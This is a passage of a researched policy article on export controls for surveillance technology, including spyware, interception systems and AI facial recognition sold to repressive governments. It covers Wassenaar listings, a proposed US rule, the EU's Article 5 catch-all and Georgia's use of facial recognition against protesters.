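# Export of AI-enabled cyber-surveillance technology to rights-abusing states

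## What is sold, who sells it and who buys it

Governments buy much of their surveillance technology from private companies, often foreign ones. The products range from software that breaks into phones to camera systems that identify faces in a crowd. Police forces use them to fight ordinary crime, but some governments also use them against journalists, political opponents and minorities. Exporting states try to limit sales to such governments through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical data abroad.

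Surveillance technology became a subject for export controls after the Arab Spring protests of 2011. Press reports indicated that Western companies had supplied interception systems and spyware to governments in North Africa and the Middle East accused of serious human rights violations. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a policy paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), cites reports on Nokia Siemens in Bahrain, Amesys in Libya and an Italian firm in Syria. The debate revived in the early 2020s, when journalists and opposition politicians, some in European democracies, turned out to be targets of spyware.

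### How an export licence works

A company that wants to sell a phone-tracking system to a foreign police force first checks its government's control list, which uses technical features to define the items that always need an export licence. If the system matches an entry, the company applies for a licence. Under the guidelines of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that adopts control lists by consensus, the application should describe the item (type, quantity, value, weight and technical performance) and identify the applicant, the purchaser, the end-user (the body that will operate the system) and the end-use (what that body will do with it).

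Officials then assess the risk and may refuse the licence because the sale threatens national or regional security, or because the buyer might use the item to violate human rights or the laws of war. They may also approve it with conditions on how the buyer uses the item. Even an unconditional approval gives the government a record of who sold what to whom. Much of this trade is in software, which can be exported by download. This is legally an intangible transfer and still requires a licence, but enforcement takes digital forensics skills that smaller states may lack.

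Control lists rely on precise definitions, so a product that does the job but falls short of the listed technical standard needs no licence. Bromley and Maletta cite reports of companies selling phone-forensics tools abroad on this basis. States can close part of the gap with a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items based on their likely use or user. The company and the officials then have to judge the buyer as well as the product, which is harder, and the control has no effect if neither of them knows or suspects what the buyer intends.

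### Covert and overt tools

SIPRI sorts covert surveillance tools, which collect or analyse communications data without the target's knowledge, into seven categories. Interception, retention and network surveillance systems draw data from telecommunications networks, and monitoring centres bring such data together. Phone interception equipment, forensics systems and spyware are aimed at the device itself. The right-hand column gives the number of companies Bromley and Maletta found making each type; many make more than one.

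| Category | What it does | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful interception systems | Let a network operator hand over users' communications data when police or intelligence agencies request it | 39 |
| Data retention systems | Let an operator store records about its users for possible later requests | 11 |
| Network surveillance systems | Intercept, collect and sometimes analyse data as it crosses an internet network | 22 |
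| Monitoring centres | Let agencies collect, store and analyse communications data from various sources | 41 |
| Mobile phone interception equipment | Tracks, identifies, intercepts and records phones from a distance, for example by imitating a phone mast | 48 |
| Digital forensics systems | Retrieve and analyse data stored on networks, computers and phones | 53 |
| Spyware | Enters a phone or computer undetected, monitors it remotely and sometimes controls it | 43 |

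SIPRI's other class, overt surveillance tools, includes facial recognition software, other biometric tools (which identify people by bodily features) and social media analytics. Bromley and Maletta leave these out of their definition of cyber-surveillance, mainly because existing export controls have not focused on them. Most states have been unwilling to go further, for fear of disrupting the trade in legitimate cybersecurity products. The omission does not imply that facial recognition does less harm.

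Control lists for surveillance technology cover dual-use items, which are products with both civilian and military or repressive uses. Yet the covert tools on these lists have hardly any civilian use. Bromley and Maletta suggest calling them "single-use", since only police and intelligence agencies have a reason to buy them. Facial recognition, which also unlocks phones, fits the definition of dual-use much better but is largely missing from the lists.

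AI plays a different part in each class. None of the seven covert categories depends on it, so an interception system that searches for keywords belongs in the same row of the table as one that transcribes and translates every call. AI lets agencies process more of the material they collect. When an agency intercepts more calls and messages than its staff could review, software can sort them by subject or work out from the traffic who is in regular contact with whom.

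Facial recognition, by contrast, uses AI at every stage. The software turns an image of a face into a string of numbers, called a template, and two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. It can compare a new template with a single stored one, as a passport gate does, or search a whole database for the closest match. Identifying strangers in a crowd requires a database search, so the system's usefulness depends on the photographs in the database. The operator also has to set a threshold for how close a match must be. A lower threshold finds more of the people the police are looking for but also produces more false matches.

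### The makers of covert tools

To find out how much of the covert industry export controls could reach, Bromley and Maletta started from earlier surveys of the industry and then read the companies' own websites and brochures. They counted a company only if it or two independent sources stated that it made one of the seven products. They assigned each company to one state, normally the one with its main production site, because a licence obligation would most likely arise there. They did not count sales offices or subsidiaries. They do not name the companies, to avoid accusing anyone by mistake.

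The count came to 188 companies in 31 states, all active in August 2025. Seven states have 65 per cent of them: the United States (35), Israel (21), the United Kingdom (18), Germany (15), Italy (13), Russia (11) and China (10). Europe, including Russia, has 51 per cent, and Africa has one company. Spyware makers are more concentrated, with 25 of the 43 in Israel, Italy and India and the rest in 15 other states.

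These firms have little in common beyond the product. Nokia and Ericsson make telephone networks and must by law build in interception or storage functions, or at least provide a connection for them. Utimaco and AQSACOM specialise in interception systems for such networks. Thales and BAE Systems are large military contractors that also sell network surveillance systems and monitoring centres, while NSO Group and Gamma International make tools for getting into devices. No single trade association represents them all, and some of the specialists may belong to none, so a firm new to export controls may not know that it needs a licence.

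The paper describes its list as incomplete, with thinner sources for China and Russia than for Europe and North America, so the ten Chinese companies are best read as a minimum. The list counts makers regardless of their sales, so a small spyware firm counts the same as a contractor the size of Thales. It also leaves out what larger states build for their own agencies.

### The trade in facial recognition

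Economists have gathered some systematic evidence about both the buyers and the sellers of facial recognition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues assembled a dataset of international sales between 2008 and 2021 for their paper *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. They began with the 1,300 sources in the bibliography of a 2019 report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each source, and a research assistant checked the results; 313 of the sources described real deals. The team then searched the websites and press coverage of every firm in the Carnegie report and of the 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in Capital IQ, a commercial database of firms worldwide.

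The April 2025 version of the paper lists 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting to 136 importing countries. China has the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Most of the analysis covers only the hundred largest economies, which reduces the total to 1,488 deals, 238 of them Chinese and 211 American. The paper has circulated since at least January 2023 and its deal counts differ between versions, so figures quoted elsewhere may not match. It also defines "surveillance AI" a little loosely. One of its sample deals, an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police, looks from its title more like digital forensics than facial recognition.

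On these counts China's lead is modest. It grows once the authors ask how China does in this technology compared with others. They estimate, for every pair of countries and every technology:

trade = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls

Here "trade" is 1 if the exporter sells that technology to the importer and 0 otherwise, and the controls include the two countries' GDP and the distance between them. The other technologies are "frontier" goods such as robotics and genomics products. The coefficient of interest, β₃, measures how much more likely China is to have a surveillance AI customer than one would expect from its record in the other technologies and from other countries' record in AI. The estimate is 0.474, or 47 percentage points, well above any other exporter's; the figure for the United States is more than 10 points lower. Beraja and colleagues attribute part of the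 advantage to domestic demand. Chinese police contracts give firms access to large amounts of government video to train their algorithms, and firms that win these contracts become more likely to export.

One weakness is that the comparison uses announcements to measure trade in surveillance AI but official statistics to measure trade in other technologies. If Chinese firms publicise their sales more readily than their competitors do, β₃ will be too high. The paper argues that companies announce even awkward deals, and reproduces press releases for an American sale to Kuwait and a Chinese one to Saudi Arabia. It also repeats the comparisons without the United States, in case American firms keep quiet about sales to autocracies, and finds very similar results. These checks help, but the number of unannounced sales is unknown.

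Strong democracies import more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies do, an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5. They are richer and buy more technology of most kinds. Relative to their other technology imports, and after adjustment for wealth, autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy surveillance AI, but the effect is small, at about 3 percentage points. The two groups differ much more in their choice of supplier. Autocracies and weak democracies average 2.2 deals from China and 0.8 from the United States, while strong democracies average 1.6 and 2.4. With the same adjustments, China is about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than expected from its other exports. The equivalent figure for the United States is indistinguishable from zero.

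Beraja and colleagues matched the deals to a database of news events and found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy from China in years of greater domestic unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. They found a similar pattern for Chinese arms, but not for mature democracies, American surveillance AI or China's other frontier technologies.

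A government that was already buying more each year might have bought the cameras anyway, so the authors checked whether purchases were climbing before the unrest. They found no sign of it, which they take to suggest that unrest causes the imports. The test is fairly weak. It compares purchases two years before the unrest with purchases one year before, and annual data cannot show whether the protests or the contract came first within a given year. "Unrest" is also a broad category, since the database includes investigations and expressions of disapproval alongside protests and violence. The result is suggestive and fits what one would expect of a worried government, but it does not prove much about any single sale.

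Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw their electoral institutions deteriorate more. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's move towards tighter political control, and they do not interpret the correlation as causal. Their figures support that caution, because imports from the United States are associated with a decline of similar size, though the estimate is noisier. This matters for export controls because, if surveillance technology is one of several purchases in a crackdown already under way, refusing a licence removes one instrument without stopping the crackdown.

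The data stop in 2021 and contain prices for only about 5 per cent of deals, but more recent spending figures exist for Africa. The Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute, found that eleven African countries had spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car-tracking systems, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026) put Nigeria's spending at over $470 million and Mauritius's at $456 million. Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries, Nyabiage wrote in the *South China Morning Post*, and Chinese banks increasingly lend the money. The loan often pays for a complete package: thousands of cameras that recognise faces and number plates, and a control room from which the police can follow people in real time.

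Buyers usually say they want these systems to fight crime. Uganda agreed to pay the Chinese company Huawei $126 million for a CCTV system with facial recognition to reduce violent crime, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*. An opposition party called the system "a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us". Western firms also sell these systems. In Phuket, Thailand, the government contracted a British company for a smart city system with facial recognition, according to CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups.

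### Georgia: imported facial recognition against protesters

One of the better documented cases of repressive use is in Georgia, where the interior ministry has bought a facial recognition system called Polyface from the Moscow company Papillon since 2013. *Seen and Silenced*, an investigation by the Berlin-based research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, traced six contracts. Most of the cameras come from the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, as Biometric Update reported. Papillon's other customers are mainly Russian police forces and governments close to Moscow, including Belarus and Tajikistan.

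Large crowds gathered outside parliament in Tbilisi night after night following the disputed parliamentary election of October 2024 and the government's decision to suspend talks on joining the European Union. Police violence did not disperse them. Protesters later received fines, often weeks or months after the event, which totalled at least 2 million lari by March 2025, according to the Georgian Young Lawyers' Association. A lecturer whom AlgorithmWatch calls Nino learned of her fine that month, when a court summoned her for blocking a road two and a half months earlier and showed her camera footage of herself crossing it. The fine was 5,000 lari (about €1,620), ten times the earlier penalty for the offence. Five months later, the authorities froze her bank accounts.

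The system searches the photographs in Georgia's civil registry, so it can identify almost any adult citizen. AlgorithmWatch describes three ways the ministry may use it. A camera can scan a crowd automatically, holding on each face for a few seconds until it has a usable image. An operator can steer the camera, zoom in on one person and run a search on the spot; the 2018 contract allowed 30 operators at once, and the 2024 contract removed the limit. The ministry can also load a watchlist of organisers or people it has already fined, and receive an alert whenever one of them appears.

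The evidence for what the ministry bought is strong, because the investigators drew on tender documents, the product's documentation and footage from the cameras. The evidence that a Polyface match led to any particular fine is more circumstantial. It includes the account of a defence lawyer, Nika Simonishvili, who heard a prosecutor let slip during a hearing, "We use Artificial Intelligence", before a colleague told the prosecutor to be quiet.

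Protesters told AlgorithmWatch that the fear of identification kept them at home. It is hard to judge how much of that is due to the software, because over the same period the government was also raising penalties, seizing the funds that paid protesters' fines and outlawing face coverings. In *Report on Developments in Georgia in Respect of Human Rights*, a fact-finding report for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Grzebyk (2026) found a pattern of violence against protesters, opposition leaders and journalists, and called for the repeal of the absolute ban on face coverings at demonstrations. Some other states also use facial recognition at protests, openly or secretly, and ban face coverings to make it work, according to an October 2026 study by the campaign group Privacy International, which the group summarises in EDRi's *New report documents authoritarian use of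 technology across the globe*.

The word "surreptitiously" fits poorly with SIPRI's label for this class of tool. The cameras in Tbilisi were in plain view, and Nino had long known about them, but she and others learned that software could put a name to each face only when the court called. The Wassenaar Arrangement's list has no entry for facial recognition. If it did, Papillon would, at least on paper, have had to ask the Russian government for a licence, because the company is based in Russia, which belongs to the arrangement.

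## The Wassenaar control list and why facial recognition is not on it

Since 1996, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed lists of arms and dual-use items. Each member applies the lists through its own law, and the Arrangement itself cannot issue or refuse an export licence. Many covert surveillance tools are on the dual-use list, but facial recognition is not.

### How an item gets onto the list

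Any member can propose a new entry. Specialists from the member governments discuss it in the Experts Group and work out the technical parameters. The plenary, a meeting of all the members normally held once a year in Vienna, then makes the decision. It works by consensus, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Any one of the 42 members can therefore keep an item off the list by objecting.

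An agreed entry has no legal force until states put it into national law. EU members do this jointly through Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation, typically about a year later. According to Bromley and Maletta, at least 22 states outside the arrangement also apply the list, including Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Each state may control more than the list requires and makes its own licensing decisions, though members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export to a non-member.

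To be added to the Wassenaar dual-use list, an item should be among the "major or key elements" for developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Human rights are not part of this test. The arrangement's licensing guidance recommends that states exporting conventional weapons consider whether the buyer might use them to violate human rights, but makes no such recommendation for dual-use items.

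Covert tools can pass a military test if it is interpreted a little loosely, because soldiers use forensics systems to read enemy fighters' phones and governments worry about spyware on their own officials' devices. Critics of facial recognition usually object that police use it against protesters and minorities. A state that wanted to list it for that reason would have to justify the listing on other grounds.

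### The five surveillance entries

Before 2012, the list covered surveillance tools only if they used strong encryption or could break it. Members have since added five entries specifically for surveillance tools.

| Entry | Added | What it covers | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.A.1.f | 2012 | Equipment that intercepts or jams mobile phones, such as devices that imitate a phone mast or create a fake Wi-Fi hotspot | Lawful interception systems, which work inside the operator's own network |
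| 5.A.1.j | 2013 | Systems that extract and index internet traffic, search it by personal details such as a name or email address, and map who is in contact with whom | Systems that do only some of these things |
| 4.A.5 | 2013 | Systems for creating, controlling or delivering intrusion software | Hacking for hire, if no controlled item crosses a border |
| 5.D.1.e | 2019 | Software with which police or intelligence agencies analyse data supplied by a communications provider | Software that analyses data from other sources, such as public social media posts |
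| 5.A.4.b | 2019 | Forensics tools that extract raw data from a device and also get round its password or other access control | Tools that copy data but cannot defeat the lock |

Two of SIPRI's seven covert categories, lawful interception systems and data retention systems, have no entry of their own on the Wassenaar list, so they need a licence under it only if their encryption is strong enough to be controlled.

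The threshold in the forensics entry excludes tools that copy everything from an unlocked phone, even if the owner unlocked it because a police officer told them to. Bromley and Maletta cite Myanmar as a case of such tools being sold without a licence, which Campbell and Chandler reported in *The Intercept* in June 2021, four months after the military coup there. The gap can also weaken controls on other tools, because some states have used forensics systems to help them install spyware (Bromley and Brockmann, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*, 2026).

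Removing the threshold set by the entry's second condition could require a licence for ordinary phone backup software, which also copies a phone's contents.

### The dispute over intrusion software

The 2013 entry on intrusion software caused the most trouble. It defines such software as "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also extract or modify data or, in some cases, take control of the device. The entry applies to systems that generate, command or deliver this software, and companion entries cover related software and technical know-how.

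This is a fair description of spyware, but companies and researchers soon objected that it also describes much computer security work. In penetration testing, a bank might hire a firm to attack its network and report the weak points, and the firm needs tools that get past the bank's defences. In vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it to the maker, often with an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in and so proves that it is real. If the maker is abroad, sending the exploit is an intangible transfer. Under the 2013 wording, the researcher might have had to wait for a licence while the flaw stayed open to attackers. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina argued in 2014 that the definitions put security research and defence at risk.

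The tester's code and the spy's code may do the same thing. The difference is whether the device's owner has agreed, which a list of technical features cannot record.

The British export control authority published guidance on the scope of the entry in 2015. It is still the only national guidance devoted to the subject, according to Bromley and Brockmann. In 2017 the Wassenaar members added explanatory notes exempting vulnerability disclosure and "cyber incident response", the work of dealing with an attack, from the controls on technical know-how. The United States has its own licence exemption for legitimate cybersecurity exports to most destinations.

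The notes do not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools, or exploits that nobody intends to report to the product's maker. A reason to control them is that buyers can turn some testing tools into weapons, and spyware uses exploits to get into phones. Some governments appear to use the entry to license the more advanced testing tools and exploits. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that the entry covers exploits unless they are connected to disclosure, and a company that develops exploits for governments and spyware makers also took it to cover its exports.

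Companies and researchers still say they do not know how the controls apply when a security firm finds a flaw and writes an exploit to test a client's defences, but the work never leads to a disclosure. Bromley and Brockmann recommend more detailed guidance, which they think could reduce the harm to security work without narrowing the controls. That seems right for the cases officials already agree on, but guidance cannot settle a case on which governments differ.

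### The US attempt to define facial recognition

Anyone drafting an entry for facial recognition would have the same problem, because a company can sell the same matching software to an airline and to an interior ministry. Drafters could use at least one technical distinction, between checking a face against a single stored template (authentication) and searching a database for a match (identification). An entry limited to identification would exclude phones and passport gates, but it would still cover civilian systems that search a database, possibly including the airline's.

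In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, proposed adding facial recognition to the American control list (Federal Register, 2024). It did not need Wassenaar's agreement or a military justification, because US law already has a "crime control" category for human rights purposes, which includes fingerprint analysers and lie detectors.

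The bureau argued that facial recognition lets the authorities track people, and guess their ethnicity or religion, on a scale that once took thousands of hours of manual work or was impossible. It also questioned whether facial recognition is an overt technology. Cameras are now so small and easy to hide, it wrote, that there is no longer "any effective difference" between systems that need the subject's active permission and those that can work clandestinely. If that is correct, the distinction between covert and overt tools is a poor basis for deciding what to control.

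The bureau said the new control was for systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but the draft entry is wider. It covers "facial recognition systems" without that qualification and exempts products for detection (noticing that a face is present), for authentication, and for access to personal devices or facilities. A shop's system for spotting known thieves would seem to need a licence under the entry, although few people would call it mass surveillance.

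A second part of the proposal would require exporters to get a licence to send any item on the American control list to a "foreign-security end user" in a country that is under a US arms embargo or a unilateral US embargo, or that Washington considers a sponsor of terrorism. The term covers bodies with the power to arrest, detain, monitor, search or use force, and contractors who do such work for them. The bureau would presume against granting a licence wherever it saw an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. It expected the whole rule to produce fewer than 200 licence applications.

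Industry had made its main objections earlier, when the bureau asked for views on surveillance exports in 2020. Of the 22 comments it received, 11 favoured controls based on the use or the user over new list entries. Exporters argued that the technology is widespread and has too many uses for a precise entry, that a broad entry would hold back innovation and American leadership, and that any entry would soon be out of date. Carmakers, for instance, were developing facial recognition for keyless entry. The exemption for access control covers that use, but other uses are harder to classify. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review could not tell whether the proposal would control an airport screen that scans a traveller's face to display the right flight and gate, and stores the image in a database that the police can access.

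Freedom House and several other civil society organisations supported the rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Commerce Department Steps Up to Protect Human Rights*. The article called the rules a major advance in curbing the spread and misuse of surveillance technology and in holding those who abuse it to account.

The details of the proposal partly support the NGOs' side. Industry preferred a control based on the user, which would have applied automatically only to items already on the control list, and only when the exporter knew that the item was meant for a security agency. The bureau could have extended it to unlisted items only by giving notice that a particular export or buyer required a licence. Without an entry for facial recognition, the control would therefore have depended largely on officials identifying the risky buyers in advance.

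Comments on the proposed facial recognition rule closed on 15 October 2024, after an extension announced in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024). In January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the whole US export control system. The review's results were still pending in September 2025, when Bromley and Maletta described the rule only as a proposal and reported no final version.

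### How much of the trade the list can reach

At least 64 states apply the Wassenaar dual-use list, and Bromley and Maletta calculate that these states host 95 per cent of the 188 makers of covert tools. The other ten makers are in China. This is very good coverage for a voluntary arrangement.

Listing a tool means that exporting it requires a licence, which a state may still grant. Only 43 states have committed to using export controls to prevent human rights abuses involving cyber-surveillance tools, either as EU members or by signing one of several voluntary agreements. These states host 68 per cent of the companies that make the tools. Some 50 companies are in states that apply the list but have not made that commitment, 32 of them in Israel or Russia. Companies can also move. After intrusion software was added to the list, FinFisher, which makes the FinSpy spyware, reportedly transferred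 that work to offices in states outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, while other companies stayed and complied.

An entry for facial recognition would leave a much larger gap than the controls on covert tools, because China is the leading exporter and is not a Wassenaar member. In the trade data of Beraja and colleagues, China accounts for 15 per cent of all facial recognition deals up to 2021 and about a quarter of those with autocracies and weak democracies. It has 5 per cent of covert-tool makers, but the comparison is rough because one figure counts sales and the other counts firms. A single deal may also be anything from a trial to a national camera network. Still, a government that could not get a licensed system from a Wassenaar member could buy one from China. Most sales to autocracies and weak democracies in the same data come from countries other than China, so an entry might still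 affect a good part of the trade, depending on how many of those countries applied it.

### Russia's veto and the agreements outside Wassenaar

Russia can block any entry, and it would have a commercial reason to block one on facial recognition because Papillon, the supplier of Georgia's system, is Russian. Members have found it harder to agree on emerging technologies since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia has vetoed several proposed additions to the list, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, and a growing number of states, together with the EU, have responded by adopting their own controls on such items.

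Members still revise the list. At the December 2025 plenary, they updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things. They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems as having "no military significance", according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement names no changes on surveillance software. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

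Some states have meanwhile made agreements that Russia cannot veto. The United States launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in 2021, and 25 states endorsed its code of conduct in March 2023. They promised to use export controls against the spread of technologies that enable serious human rights abuses, to write common guidelines for assessing exports, and to share information on transfers and refusals. The code refers to "surveillance tools and other technologies", which is broad enough to include facial recognition. The code is voluntary, and the initiative relied heavily on the Biden administration. President Trump had not formally ended the initiative by September 2025, but Bromley and Maletta thought it unclear whether the United States would keep leading it.

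France and the United Kingdom started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities. Officials involved say it focuses on spyware, hacking for hire, and software flaws and exploits, so it doesn't cover facial recognition. Its code of practice for states, adopted in April 2025, is voluntary too. States that endorse it agree to license exports only to "a specific end-user and for a defined lawful and legitimate purpose", and to consider the risk of internal repression. By March 2026 it had 27 supporters, including the United States and Italy. Israel and India, which together have 16 of the 43 spyware makers, were not among them.

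Bromley and Brockmann wrote their guide, with British government funding, to help these states do what they had promised. Much of the advice is practical. Licensing officials often do not know which companies to contact, because many makers of intrusion tools avoid export control conferences. In one country, officials asked the agencies that buy surveillance tools for the military and police who their suppliers were. The guide also recommends publishing the results of enforcement cases and exchanging information with other states and NGOs about exports that the lists do not cover.

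It recommends wider use of catch-all controls for those exports, and the British example is the most relevant to facial recognition. In 2022 the United Kingdom changed its rules so that officials can require a licence for unlisted items that may be intended for the armed forces, police or intelligence services of an embargoed destination, and it added China to those destinations. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used the rules on several types of surveillance technology. The rules depend on who the user is, so officials do not have to define facial recognition or decide whether it is covert. They do not apply to police forces in countries outside Britain's list of embargoed destinations.

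## The EU's control on unlisted surveillance technology

Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which took effect in September 2021, contains a catch-all control specifically for surveillance technology. Unlike the British rules, it applies to exports to any country outside the EU. But it covers only tools for covert surveillance, so it is doubtful how much facial recognition it covers.

### The negotiations

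The European Commission began reviewing the EU's dual-use rules in 2011 and proposed a new regulation in September 2016. A draft leaked that summer classed biometric tools, location trackers and deep packet inspection (examining the contents of internet traffic as it crosses a network) as cyber-surveillance technology. Bromley (2017), in *Export Controls, Human Security and Cyber-surveillance Technology*, reports that industry and some member states feared the effect on European companies, especially in telecoms and IT. The Commission left all three categories out of the September proposal, before formal negotiations began.

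The proposal still included lawful interception systems. Telephone networks must by law allow for interception, so requiring a licence for these systems could mean requiring one for whole networks. Three of the world's five network manufacturers were then European. Industry representatives argued that the rule would put European manufacturers at a disadvantage against suppliers elsewhere, meaning Huawei and ZTE. Interception systems from those suppliers might also come with fewer restrictions on their use.

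The Commission also wanted a separate EU control list for surveillance technology, which it could extend without waiting for the international regimes. The first entries would have been monitoring centres and data retention systems. NGOs and the European Parliament broadly welcomed the idea. Business associations objected that an EU-only control would make European firms less competitive. EU-only entries might also confuse some governments outside the EU, which copy the EU's list into their own law because it combines the lists of all the regimes.

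The catch-all in the proposal was much broader than the one the EU eventually adopted. It applied to every unlisted dual-use item, and to terrorism as well as human rights violations. It also obliged companies to exercise due diligence by investigating the buyer and the likely use of the product. The German industry federation BDI objected that the duty was unclear, even though breaching it could lead to prison. The chemical industry's association expected companies to apply for more licences than necessary or stop selling certain goods to some regions. Parliament's trade committee wanted to keep the catch-all but restrict it to surveillance technology and drop the reference to terrorism, and the final regulation does both.

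In July 2017 Access Now, Amnesty International and other NGOs called for a duty to refuse a licence wherever there was a substantial risk of human rights violations, or where the law in the buyer's country fell short of human rights standards. The regulation does not require refusal in these cases, but governments must "take into account" the EU's criteria for arms exports, which include the risk of internal repression, as Bromley and Maletta explain. GRIP (2022), a Belgian peace research group, reports that various NGOs still welcomed the regulation for the place it gives to fundamental rights. It describes Article 5 as one of the most controversial parts of the reform.

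### What counts as a cyber-surveillance item

Article 5 applies to cyber-surveillance items. Under Article 2(20), these are dual-use items that somebody has "specially designed" for the "covert surveillance of natural persons". They work by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data taken from an information or telecommunication system. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) explain most of the terms in this definition.

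They do not address the term **"dual-use"**. Intrusion software and phone interceptors have few civilian or military uses, as Bromley pointed out in 2017, so a strict reading of the definition might exclude some of the tools it is meant to cover. The EU's Court of Justice may soon rule on how broadly to read the term, in a case about aircraft. Austria let a manufacturer export a two-seat plane and related technology to Myanmar's air force in 2019, but blocked a similar export in 2023 because the air force could use the planes for pilot training and reconnaissance, and so contribute to human rights violations.

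In a non-binding opinion in September 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta recommended a broad reading that takes account of security concerns and human rights violations. She added that this would not give governments unlimited discretion to restrict trade, according to Euractiv's *Un avis de la CJUE soutient une définition plus large des biens*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. A broad reading would help control interception tools but make little difference to facial recognition, which is clearly dual-use but harder to fit within other parts of the definition.

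**"Specially designed"** is the hardest requirement to apply to facial recognition. Under the guidelines, covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the product's development, although the product may have other uses. Developers of face-matching software can usually reply that they built it to match faces for any customer. The same paragraph also includes a looser test, which an item meets if its technical features are suitable for covert surveillance and "objectively enable" it. Most face-matching software would pass this looser test, but much of it would fail the stricter one.

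Under the guidelines, **covert surveillance** occurs when people are unaware of a tool's presence or of what it is doing, and so cannot avoid it or change their behaviour. Surveillance in a public place can be covert if somebody diverts the data to a purpose unknown to the people concerned. On this reading, the surveillance in Tbilisi was arguably covert, even though the cameras were in plain view. Bromley and Maletta were more doubtful in a SIPRI commentary of October 2024. They found it hard to see how a system that takes its images from publicly visible cameras could be specially designed for covert surveillance. Their point is strong, because the police can keep a system secret without its maker having designed it for secrecy.

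**"Natural persons"** are living human beings, so a tool for monitoring machines, sites or companies does not qualify.

The definition covers monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data, so a tool that only analyses data can qualify. But the data must come from an information or telecommunication system. The guidelines exclude video-surveillance cameras, even high-resolution ones, because they film people directly. Software that searches recorded video on a server, however, analyses data from such a system. Under the guidelines, cameras combined with AI could also be a cyber-surveillance item when taken as a complete system. A company that sells a whole "smart city" package might therefore need a licence even if its camera supplier does not.

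The guidelines reach no firm conclusion on facial and emotion recognition. These technologies do not automatically fall under the definition, but those that can monitor or analyse stored video "could". The exporter then has to examine whether the software is specially designed for covert surveillance. The passage on location tracking is even vaguer. It describes how police track suspects and companies track employees or shoppers, but does not explain which products meet the definition. Businesses that commented on a first draft in 2023 had asked for concrete examples and case studies, and SIPRI's commentary criticises the final version for leaving them out.

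### How Article 5 works

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the Dual-Use Regulation, restricts exports of unlisted cyber-surveillance items intended for internal repression, serious human rights violations or serious breaches of the laws of war (international humanitarian law). Internal repression includes torture, summary executions, disappearances and arbitrary detention. Human rights violations usually count as serious if they are systematic or widespread, but a single violation can be serious because of its effect on the victim. A finding by the United Nations, the EU or the Council of Europe is strong evidence, though the guidelines do not require one.

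Four paragraphs of the article create or allow controls:

| Paragraph | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1) | The licensing authority informs the exporter that the item is or may be intended for one of the three uses | The exporter needs a licence |
| 5(2) | The exporter is aware, from its own due diligence, that the item is intended for one of them | The exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
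| 5(3) | The exporter has grounds for suspecting such a use, and its member state has extended the control to suspicion | The exporter needs a licence under national law |
| 5(6) | All member states agree that essentially identical exports should need a licence | The Commission publishes the items in the EU's Official Journal |

An authority can thus act on the possibility of misuse, while an exporter has to come forward only if it is "aware" that misuse is intended, which requires positive knowledge and not just a theoretical risk. Soon after the regulation took effect, the German licensing authority, BAFA, issued guidance that tried to keep companies from avoiding this duty by asking no questions. Under the guidance, a company also counts as aware if it has sources from which it could learn the facts "without special effort", and it may not ignore easily found information about human rights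 in the destination country, according to WorldECR's *BAFA* (2021). The 2024 guidelines also call for exporters to take active steps to find out about intended misuse.

The Council of the European Union lists red flags for companies to check. Some concern the product. The seller may have advertised it for covert surveillance, or there may be information that a government has misused a similar product or that somebody has used it unlawfully against an EU citizen. Others concern the buyer, such as an obvious relationship with a government with a record of repression, or past exports of surveillance tools to countries where abuses followed. The list also covers parts, so a company should check whether its product could help set up a larger system known for misuse.

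### An example

Suppose a German company makes software that searches recorded video for a chosen face. The police in a state that jails peaceful protesters want to use it on archived footage from their street cameras, which the government has told the public are for managing traffic. In their tender, they ask for a way to identify people who attended demonstrations.

The company first checks Annex I, which has no entry for facial recognition. Unless the software contains encryption strong enough to need a licence, the company next checks the definition in Article 2(20). The software clearly meets most of that definition. It analyses data about living people, the data comes from a computer system, and the surveillance is covert because the police use traffic footage for a purpose unknown to the people in it.

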